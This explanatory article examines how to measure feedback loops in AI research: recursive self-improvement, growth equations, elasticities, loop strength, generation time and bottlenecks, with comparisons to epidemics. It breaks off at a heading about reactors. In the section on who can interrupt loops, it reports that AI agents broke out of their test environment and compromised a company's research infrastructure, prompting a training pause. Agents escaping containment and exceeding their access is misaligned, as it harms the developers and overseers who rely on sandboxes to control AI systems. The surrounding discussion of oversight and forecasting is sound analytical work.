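# How to measure feedback loops in AI research, and how they compare with loops in other fields

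## What the loop is and which quantities describe it

In a feedback loop, a system's output later becomes an input to the same system. AI research now contains one, because AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. This is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some forecasters expect it to speed up progress modestly, while others expect it to compress years of progress into months. A handful of companies hold most of the data that could settle the disagreement.

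An ordinary turn of the loop might start when a researcher has an idea for a cheaper way to train a model and asks the current model to write the code for an experiment. The experiment shows that the idea works, the company trains its next model that way, and that model writes better code for the following experiment.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) documents a small turn of this kind. AlphaEvolve is an agent, a program in which AI models work through a task over many steps. Google's Gemini models propose changes to code, and the program runs and scores each version and builds on the best. It made one routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The routine therefore takes up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%.

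### Four claims that people run together

AI already helps with research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation do 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Both figures measure activity rather than how much faster the research goes, and Anthropic warns that counting lines of code exaggerates the gain.

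A stronger claim is that AI could replace the researchers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define R&D automatability as the point at which AI can, on its own, make technical improvements that at least match those of human researchers at equal cost. Companies might still employ people after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. No known system has reached this threshold. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. At OpenAI, people still choose the research priorities, though the company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

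Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up even when people, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. This is hard to check because those inputs have not stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. With inputs growing that quickly, fast progress would be unsurprising even without a loop.

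The boldest claim about the loop concerns an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid and escalating growth in AI capability driven by the loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for years of advances compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capability that becomes infinite in finite time, which hardly anyone literally expects. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats such an infinity as a sign that the equation predicting it stops matching reality at some earlier date.

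Researchers use the term RSI for different points on this range. Anthropic uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Sarma and colleagues apply it to any AI system that contributes to its own improvement, and Ord includes cases where humans do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, instead distinguishes systems that improve against a fixed outside test from open-ended systems that also rewrite the test, and calls only the latter RSI. Given the same evidence, the claim that RSI has begun is therefore true by Ord's definition and false by Anthropic's.

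### Good's argument and its missing step

The argument that replacing researchers leads to an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

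Good's argument is sound as far as the design of a better machine, but an explosion doesn't follow from that alone. Suppose the first machine designs one that scores 10 points higher on some scale of ability, that machine designs a successor 5 points better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none ever scores more than 20 points above the first. Even if the gains stay equal, progress slows if each design takes twice as long as the one before.

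Research normally has diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. But in Good's argument, better or cheaper AI researchers add to research effort, so the workforce grows as ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, the compute of one leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. An AI workforce of that size would almost certainly bring a burst of progress. Whether progress then keeps accelerating or slows depends on how much each new advance adds to the workforce, which has to be measured.

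AI that only assists researchers does not necessarily make progress keep accelerating. If AI doubles the speed at which researchers work, and later models leave that figure unchanged, progress speeds up once and then holds its new speed. But acceleration does not require AI to replace researchers fully. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, human labour can stay fixed while each better AI system raises its productivity, and a large enough rise would make progress self-reinforcing.

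Even a real self-sustaining acceleration can be short. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only the parts of training where it can easily check its own results. Further progress on those parts soon adds little to overall progress, because the other parts limit it. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a routine that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only double.

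### Software, chips and money

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI can feed back into its own development, based on what the AI improves.

In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and code. The main delay is training a new model, which Forethought estimated takes about three months. Chan and colleagues still put it at three months or more for some runs in 2026. Developers can shorten the wait with post-training, the cheaper adjustments they make to a model after its main training run. Forethought expects AI to automate this loop first because the work is digital and the laboratories have direct access to their own workflows.

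In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which it has started to do in a small way. AlphaEvolve proposed a simpler arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips in 2025, and Google now regularly uses the agent in designing the next generation, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). A better design helps AI research only after factories have adapted to it and made chips in quantity, which takes many months. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more chip factories. This loop is even slower because a new factory takes years to build.

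The slow loops may well be stronger. Forethought very roughly puts the odds that each loop could by itself sustain accelerating progress at 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production gets the highest odds because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots, whereas twice as much software research may yield less than twice the improvement. These odds are judgements from limited data, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

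Another loop runs through revenue. Better models earn more money, which buys more compute, which is used to build better models. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that leading companies expand their computing power three- to fourfold a year while their revenue grows four- to fivefold. Cunningham and colleagues cite lower revenue growth, about threefold, and add that investors rather than customers still fund most of the laboratories' spending. Chip purchases today therefore depend largely on expected revenue, and expectations can rise faster than the models improve or collapse while the models are still improving. More use and a larger economy also generate more training data. Cunningham and colleagues expect all these economic loops to run more slowly than the software loop.

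### The basic measures

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1% more compute for experiments raises the rate of discovery by 0.4%, the elasticity is 0.4. Elasticities are convenient for describing loops because they multiply along a chain. If a 1% gain in training efficiency raises a model's capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability raises research output by 0.3%, then the efficiency gain raises research output by 0.6%.

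Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the idea to investors in a video that Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model needs 100 units of compute, a fourfold "compute multiplier" lets the company train the same model with 25, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Such gains are large over long periods. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026.

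In an AI research loop, making AI more efficient is different from making it more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as the research output per unit of compute on the tasks it already performs. According to the paper, a model of the loop that treats the two as interchangeable implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's best-known researchers.

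Compute has three uses. Training compute produces the model that a company releases, experimental compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models for customers and the company's own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but no laboratory publishes the size of that share. A chip running an agent cannot test the agent's idea at the same time, so a company with many automated researchers may run short of experimental compute.

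Capability has no natural unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines AI models' scores on many standard tests, called benchmarks, into one number. A single benchmark becomes useless once the best models get nearly everything right. The index links old and new benchmarks statistically, using models tested on both, so it can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. A score of 160 is 40 points above 120, but that doesn't mean the model is a third more capable.

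Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature gained 6 points a year. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that AI can complete, as the research organisation METR measures it. At that rate, 14 points a year is nearly three doublings, close to the doubling every four months that Anthropic reports. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both measures rest on test tasks, and developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

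An elasticity is a ratio of percentage changes, which are not meaningful on a scale without a true zero, such as ECI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that each ECI point multiplies capability by the same factor. On their figures, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points.

### Four questions to ask of any feedback loop

Loop strength is the combined effect of one turn of the loop, on a scale where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Evidence that AI writes most of a company's code is not enough to determine loop strength, because it covers only one link in the chain. The calculation also requires measuring how much that code contributes to research, how much the research improves the next model, and how much that model adds to further research.

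The time taken by one turn of the loop is what Ord calls the generation time, which he regards as neglected. Two loops of equal strength behave very differently if one takes three months per turn and the other takes five years. The generation time may also shrink as the loop runs, and Ord shows that growth towards infinity in finite time requires it to shrink rapidly towards zero.

A bottleneck is an input that limits output however much the others grow, and AI research has several candidates. Chan and colleagues list compute for experiments, data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. They note that after 2028 the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress, though models can now produce some of their own training data in fields where a computer can check the answers. Anthropic expects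 human code review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

Loops differ in who can interrupt them. Chen and colleagues grade systems by the human role: a person approves every change, a person audits the results of an automatic check, or no person is involved. Nearly all the published work they surveyed falls in the middle group. Chan and colleagues warn that a government, as an outsider, could miss a good deal of automation because companies use their newest systems internally first.

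OpenAI interrupted part of its loop in the summer of 2026. After agents broke out of their test environment and compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August it imposed further restrictions on its Astra model. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, but researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

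## Writing the loop as an equation

The standard equation for the software loop comes from growth economics. Economists in the early 1990s had built models in which more researchers meant faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted these models, because research had expanded greatly and growth had not sped up. Much of the recent work on RSI starts from his modified model, which expresses loop strength as a ratio of two numbers.

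### The Jones model

Applied to AI research, the equation is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the amount by which it rises per unit of time, L is the quantity of research labour, and δ is a constant for the general productivity of researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

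More researchers push the growth rate up, and a higher level of efficiency pulls it down.

The exponent λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the speed by only 41%, and doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research with manufacturing. A company that doubles all its factories can make twice as many of the same goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing because the discoveries have already been made.

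The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and efficiency has risen fourfold, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth in efficiency that they did before. Researchers can make each discovery only once, and in AI they have already made some of the easy ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

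If β is positive but below 1, past discoveries still help research, so the same team adds a larger absolute amount to A each year, although the percentage gain shrinks. If β is above 1, the absolute gain shrinks too. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β above 1 for the US economy as a whole.

With a constant number of researchers, any positive β makes efficiency growth slow down. Growth stays steady only if the workforce grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. If the workforce grows by n% a year, efficiency growth settles at λ/β times n% a year. With a λ/β of 0.5, for example, a workforce that grows 10% a year sustains 5% annual growth in efficiency.

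The same ratio is the return to research, meaning that 1% more research effort eventually raises efficiency by λ/β per cent. Extra researchers speed up progress at first, but the speed-up fades as they use up the easier ideas.

### Letting AI do the research

In Jones's model the number of researchers depends on population growth, which comes from outside the model. Suppose instead that AI can do all AI research as well as people can. The workforce is then the number of AI researchers that the available compute can run. Ord writes this as L = C · A, where C is compute. If efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting C · A in place of L gives

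dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and the percentage growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of efficiency now doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, but it also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the speed by 2^β. Progress therefore keeps accelerating if λ/β is greater than 1. If the ratio equals 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate, and if it is less than 1, growth slows.

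Compute is only a multiplier in this equation, so a company with more chips progresses faster at every point but is no closer to the threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a different model. In that model, extra compute, money or human effort speeds up progress but doesn't necessarily change whether improvements amplify one another.

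Papers use r for different quantities. *Efficiency vs Capability* uses it for returns of the form λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both equal 1 at the threshold, where λ equals β, but they differ elsewhere. With a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.2, the ratio is 2 but the exponent is 1.2, so an r of 1.2 describes a much stronger loop in Ord's notation than in that of *Efficiency vs Capability*.

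The substitution L = C · A also assumes that training and running a model become more efficient at the same rate. A reflects the compute needed to train a model, but the size of the AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run it. *Efficiency vs Capability* lets the two rates differ by adding η, the percentage gain in AI research output per unit of compute that comes with a 1% gain in technology. The threshold is then λη/β = 1. If running efficiency improved only half as fast as training efficiency, η would be 0.5 and λ/β would have to exceed 2 to pass the threshold.

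The value of β may also be different for AI researchers than for people. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that human scientists must learn more and more before they can contribute, which may not slow an AI that can absorb far more existing knowledge. The other is that the easy discoveries run out, which would presumably slow an AI too.

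### What crossing the threshold looks like

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Because the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), each later doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. The table gives the results in months for loops slightly above, exactly at and slightly below the threshold.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
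| 0.15 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 39 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| −0.15 | 6.7 | 15.3 | 100 |

This calculation assumes that the speed stays at its starting value throughout each doubling. If the speed also changed during each doubling, the totals would be about 37 months instead of 39, and 106 instead of 100.

The loop above the threshold takes a little over three years to complete ten doublings, which raise efficiency about a thousandfold, while the loop below it takes more than eight. The difference is small at first, with the second doubling complete after 11.4 months in the loop above the threshold and 12.7 months in the loop below it. Current measures of algorithmic efficiency are far too rough to detect that gap, even though the faster loop is already on a path that, according to the equation, reaches infinite efficiency after about 61 months.

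Burtsev points out that crossing the threshold need not look sudden, and that fast progress does not prove a loop has crossed it. In his model, the rate of amplification passes smoothly through zero at the threshold, and delays in the loop make a newly self-amplifying system even harder to recognise. He concludes that researchers should measure how much each generation of AI adds to the next, and how much harder research is becoming, rather than the slope of a benchmark score.

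The infinity comes from making dA/dt proportional to a power of A. Ord shows that if dA/dt were instead proportional to A times its logarithm, growth would still accelerate for ever, but A would be finite at every date.

### More researchers and better researchers

In the Jones equation λ is a constant, so doubling the workforce speeds up research by the same proportion whether the number of researchers goes from ten to twenty or from one billion to two billion. A large enough workforce could therefore make research go at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

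AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and extra chips allow more runs at once without shortening any of them. A million AI researchers would also have to divide up the promising directions and learn from one another's results. Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools that let many researchers work usefully at once, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If these tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual threshold still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the rest of the technology improves, the acceleration still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

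In Trammell's model, a λ/β above 1 is thus still necessary for self-sustaining acceleration but no longer guarantees it. How much this matters is unknown, because hardly anyone has studied how well AI research divides among very large numbers of agents. AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without training. They also share biases, which makes duplicate work more likely. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and recording how much each group achieves in a set time.

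The equation also includes the number of researchers but not their ability, so Ord calls its result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, since an AI that can already do all the research could also work on making itself more intelligent. But AI cannot yet do all the research, and until it can, a larger workforce may not help much.

*Efficiency vs Capability* models this earlier stage, treating research as many tasks in which doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. If only efficiency improves, AI work becomes abundant, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can perform more of the tasks, but a fixed amount of compute is spread across them, so each gets less.

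Each kind of improvement has its own threshold. For efficiency it is the λη/β = 1 given above. For capability it is

λμ / ((1−σ)β) = 1

where μ is the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks shrinks when technology improves by 1%, and σ measures how easily one task makes up for another, from 0 (not at all) towards 1. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1, and in the long run the smaller one determines how fast it accelerates.

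In this model, AI never has to take over every task. Some tasks always need people, but as their share shrinks, the same people can concentrate on fewer tasks. If σ is 0.5, halving the human-only share quadruples the maximum amount of research that a fixed staff could support with unlimited AI help. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments or training could stop the acceleration even if both conditions held.

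### Multiplying along paths and adding them up

A real laboratory involves more quantities than labour and efficiency, so Cunningham and colleagues draw the loop as a graph. Each quantity is a point, and an arrow labelled with an elasticity runs from each input to whatever it helps produce. They find the total effect of algorithmic efficiency on its own rate of improvement by multiplying the elasticities along each path from efficiency to that rate, then adding the products. A total above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration, because a 1% rise in efficiency then raises the rate of improvement by more than 1%.

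The basic graph has two paths. One runs directly from efficiency to its rate of improvement and has an elasticity of 1−β, as in Jones's model. The other runs through capability. More efficient training produces a more capable model, which makes further discoveries faster.

As an invented example, let β be 0.4, so the direct path contributes 0.6. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and that 1% more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.15%. The second path then contributes 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. The total is 0.9, so progress slows unless people or compute are added from outside. If later models are more useful in research and the 0.15 rises to 0.25, the second path contributes 0.5, the total rises to 1.1, and progress accelerates.

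The same rule applies to the fully automated case, where a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to the AI workforce, which raises the rate of discovery by λ%. Adding the direct effect of efficiency on discovery, 1−β, gives Ord's exponent, 1−β+λ.

Dividing the second path by β gives the loop strength directly. In the example it rises from 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 to 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Cunningham and colleagues go a step further by assuming that human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute all act through one quantity, research effort. Loop strength is then the product of three terms:

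- the return to research, λ/β
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%
- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%

The assumption lets researchers use historical data on human effort to predict the effect of AI effort. It is a strong assumption because it requires ideas to get harder to find at the same rate whether humans or AI do the research.

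The graph method requires only the current size of each elasticity, not a theory of how people, AI and compute combine. The result therefore holds only for the present. When an input becomes a bottleneck, the graph keeps the same arrows, but the elasticity on one of them falls. For instance, if AI proposes more experiments than a company has the chips to run, further gains in capability add less to the rate of discovery, and a total above 1 can drop below it.

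### Several loops at once

Adding the paths is enough when algorithmic efficiency is the only thing that builds up over time. Once better AI also earns money that buys compute, compute becomes a second growing stock, and each stock affects the growth of the other.

Aghion and colleagues worked out a case with two stocks, ideas and capital. New ideas raise economic output, part of the output pays for machines, and the machines do some of the research that produces ideas. In their model the combined loop reaches infinity in finite time if

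(effect of ideas on output) / (1 − automated share of production) × (automated share of research) / β > 1

Here β has the same meaning as in Jones's model, and the effect of ideas on output is an elasticity. If machines do half the tasks in production and half of those in research, and β is 0.5, the left side is twice the effect of ideas on output. The condition then holds if 1% more ideas raises output by more than 0.5%, even though people still do half the tasks.

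That result depends on machines being able to make up for scarce human labour. Aghion and colleagues consider it more natural to assume that machines can do so only partly. In that case, the human tasks eventually limit research, and a single wave of automation does not change the long-run growth rate, at least when ideas are getting harder to find. But if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers can support steady exponential growth by concentrating on fewer and fewer tasks.

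Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the approach to a whole network of research sectors, each of which can raise the productivity of research in the others. Their method arranges the elasticities in a matrix, with a row and a column for every stock. Each entry is the percentage by which the growth of the row's stock, measured in units added per year, rises when the column's stock rises by 1%. For ideas and capital, with the shares above and an effect of ideas on output of 0.6, the matrix is:

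| | 1% more ideas | 1% more capital |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas per year | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| New capital per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The dominant eigenvalue summarises the matrix in a single number. If the matrix is applied repeatedly to an initial push, the result eventually grows or shrinks by this factor each time. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue exceeds 1. Here it is 0.5 + √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 1.05. Neither stock could accelerate by itself, since each has an effect of only 0.5 on its own growth, but together they can. If the 0.6 were 0.4, the eigenvalue would be about 0.95 and growth would slow. The formula of Aghion and colleagues gives 1.2 and 0.8 for the same two cases, so its scale is different, but it crosses 1 at the same point.

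In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research from the start, so it does not predict when that would happen. The researchers also found that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, which agrees with the capability condition in *Efficiency vs Capability*.

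Cunningham and colleagues apply the matrix to an AI developer and reduce it to a sum of three loops: the software loop, a loop through revenue that pays for training compute and data, and a loop through revenue that pays for the compute behind experiments and AI researchers. Progress accelerates if the three add up to more than 1, even if each is less than 1. The calculation needs five more elasticities than the software loop alone. It also assumes that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to output, which is doubtful while investors fund most of that spending.

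The same mathematics applies to several laboratories. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be above the threshold even when each member is below it, because each benefits from the others' published results, shared software and former staff. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration of the whole field.

### Acceleration that stays narrow or stops

The software loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, but not necessarily at medicine, law or running a business. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for acceleration, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate with little effect on the economy.

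They expect the dividing line to depend largely on how easy the work is to check. A program can measure whether a new algorithm runs faster, and much of mathematics and coding is also easy to check. AI could advance very quickly on such tasks and slowly on those where a good result takes months to recognise or training data are scarce. The split is a simplification, because progress on the first kind of task may eventually lead to progress on the second. Even without that, rapid advances in coding alone would affect the economy.

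Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much each efficiency gain still improves it. Suppose the elasticities in the software loop add up to 1.1, so that algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but each 1% rise in efficiency shrinks the effect of further gains on broad capability by 0.2%. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for broad capability subtracts this loss from the total, which leaves 0.9. Because this is below 1, broad capability grows at a decreasing rate even though algorithmic efficiency is accelerating.

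A growth spurt within AI research itself can be worked out in numbers. Imagine that training a model requires two processes, and that the compute each one uses adds up to the total cost. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the first process uses 10 units of compute and the second uses 90, and AI improves only the second. When AI halves the compute the second process needs, the total falls from 100 to 55, and overall efficiency rises by 82%. The next halving brings the total to 32.5, a gain of 69%. The fifth halving raises efficiency by only 22%, and the total can never fall below 10, however many halvings follow.

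The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the second process is that process's share of the total cost. The share starts at 90% and is down to 22% after the process's cost has halved five times. In the long run, each further doubling of A₂ halves the share. As the share falls, the loop through capability weakens, because improving the second process barely improves the next model. This is how a growth spurt ends in the model of Cunningham and colleagues. During the spurt, the loop can really be above the threshold, and it may be impossible to tell from the early rate of progress how large the other process is.

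Progress speeds up again if AI starts to improve the first process too. That is harder if the first process takes a lot of resources to check, as a new model architecture does. Cunningham and colleagues recommend recording which kinds of algorithm AI-assisted research is improving, because a single figure for overall efficiency would hide a growing imbalance.

Even without such an imbalance, an acceleration can end because research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. The Jones equation excludes this possibility because it keeps β constant. Burtsev instead lets the difficulty rise steeply as AI nears the limit of what one research approach can achieve. In his model, a loop can pass the threshold, accelerate for a while and then drop below it. A major scientific advance could then raise the limit and allow another period of acceleration.

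## How long one turn takes, compared with reactors and epidemics

In practice, a gain in efficiency enlarges the AI workforce only after a full turn of the loop, although the growth equation assumes that every gain does so at once. This delay determines how fast any loop runs, and Ord calculates how quickly the delay must shrink for capability to become infinite in finite time.

Ord borrows "generation time" from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time between one birth, infection or fission and those it leads to. In AI research, the generation time runs from an improvement in a model to when that improvement raises research output. The interval between product releases can be much shorter. If a company starts a new model every two months and takes eight months to build each one, it will release models two months apart, but a gain in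 one model will take about eight months to show up in a model built with its help.

### Ord's two conditions

Ord describes a loop by the time each turn takes and the amount each turn adds to capability. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if the loop meets two conditions, and only then:

- Zeno condition: the durations of infinitely many turns add up to a finite time.
- Boundlessness condition: the gains from those turns add up to more than any finite amount.

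Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many turns fit into that time, because a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite amount. Even infinitely many turns leave capability below a ceiling if each gain is half the one before, as in the earlier example of machines that design slightly better machines.

The Zeno condition is met only if the turns shrink towards zero quickly enough. Turns of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet it, because their total never exceeds two years. Turns of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly. The first 100 take 5.2 years, the first 10,000 take 9.8, and the total grows without limit.

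A loop must meet both conditions to reach infinity, however strongly it meets one of them. Ord imagines a loop whose turns shrink as 1/n while each turn multiplies capability A by 2^A. It never reaches infinity. A second loop, whose turns shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, does reach infinity, even if the nth turn adds only 1/n to capability. In practice, though, the first loop grows far faster. If both start with a capability of 1 and a first turn of one year, the first loop's capability has 620 digits after 25 months, while the second loop needs about a century to reach infinity. Proving that a loop cannot reach infinity therefore does little to show that it will be slow.

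Ord's simplest example of a loop that meets both conditions comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 supposed that AI takes over the research that doubles computing speed. Each doubling also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first takes 2 years, the second 1 year, the third 6 months, and the whole infinite series takes 4 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that an infinite series of improvements can still finish in a finite time when progress is slower than this. It does if the nth generation of machines works n² times as fast as the first, but not if it works only n times as fast.

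### A loop with a fastest possible turn

Now suppose that no turn of Solomonoff's loop can take less than three months. The turns last 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also lasts 3. After four years, when the original loop reaches infinity, this one has doubled five times, a 32-fold gain. From then on it doubles four times a year, so it grows extremely fast, 16-fold a year, but at a constant rate.

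Ord thinks it very likely that each turn has some minimum length. He estimates that a turn of the loops in AI research takes anywhere from decades, to develop a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, to months, for a better main training run, to seconds, for changes to the software around a model. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out unless the model itself improves. He sketches a possible explosion in which growth starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as AI shortens each turn. Once turns can't get any shorter, growth settles at a much faster but steady rate, and it finally levels off.

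The rate is steady only if each turn multiplies capability by the same factor. If the factor grows, progress can keep accelerating even if each turn takes the same time. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a delay to the Jones equation, making the size of the AI workforce depend on efficiency some months earlier, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on current efficiency. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in finite time.

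Their illustration uses a λ/β of 1.39 and an initial pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, efficiency becomes infinite after about 17 months. With a three-month delay and the same initial pace, solving their equation gives only about a tenfold gain by that date, so the delay matters long before efficiency approaches infinity. The loop still accelerates with the delay. In the long run, the logarithm of efficiency doubles about every 6.4 months, so a system that had improved a thousandfold would have improved roughly a millionfold 6.4 months later.

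Burtsev derives a speed limit from the same kind of delay. He follows a small extra improvement as it passes through the loop and asks how quickly its effects multiply. His reproduction number, R, plays the part of loop strength, and τ is the time an improvement takes to return as higher research productivity. However much compute or staff a company adds, the effects cannot grow faster than

ln R / τ

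With an R of 1.5 and a delay τ of half a year, the shortest possible doubling time is about ten months. Halving the delay doubles the maximum growth rate. Getting the same increase from a stronger loop would require squaring R, from 1.5 to 2.25. The half-year delay is Burtsev's assumption, not a measurement.

Outsiders cannot infer the generation time from the speed of progress. Suppose each turn takes six months and successive turns multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The average doubling time falls from six months to three months and then to six weeks, even though each turn still takes six months. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later reinforcement learning.

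### Two epidemics with the same reproduction number

Burtsev's limit has the same form as the growth rate of a simple epidemic. There, R is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Imagine two diseases that both have an R of 2, one with a generation time of 5 days and the other with 15. If every infection happens exactly on schedule, a single case leads to the following numbers of new infections:

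| Day | 5-day generation time | 15-day generation time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 2 |
| 30 | 64 | 4 |
| 60 | 4,096 | 16 |

To stop either disease, health authorities must prevent more than half of all infections, whatever the generation time. But they must start sooner if the generation time is shorter. If they need 30 days to prepare, they face 64 new infections with the shorter generation time and 4 with the longer one.

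R cannot be calculated from an epidemic's growth rate alone. If new infections double every 5 days, R could be 2 with a 5-day generation time or 8 with a 15-day one. To make the epidemic shrink, authorities would have to prevent more than half of infections in the first case and more than seven-eighths in the second. Similarly, if AI capability doubles every six months, each turn of the loop could double it in six months or multiply it by eight in eighteen. Growth in staff and compute makes the loop's effect even harder to isolate, as a steady arrival of infected travellers would in an epidemic.

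An epidemic slows as people become immune, much as research slows when the easy ideas run out. An important difference is that AI can shorten the next turn of its own loop by speeding up experiments or training, whereas the spread of a disease does not normally shorten its generation time.

### Why reactors respond slowly

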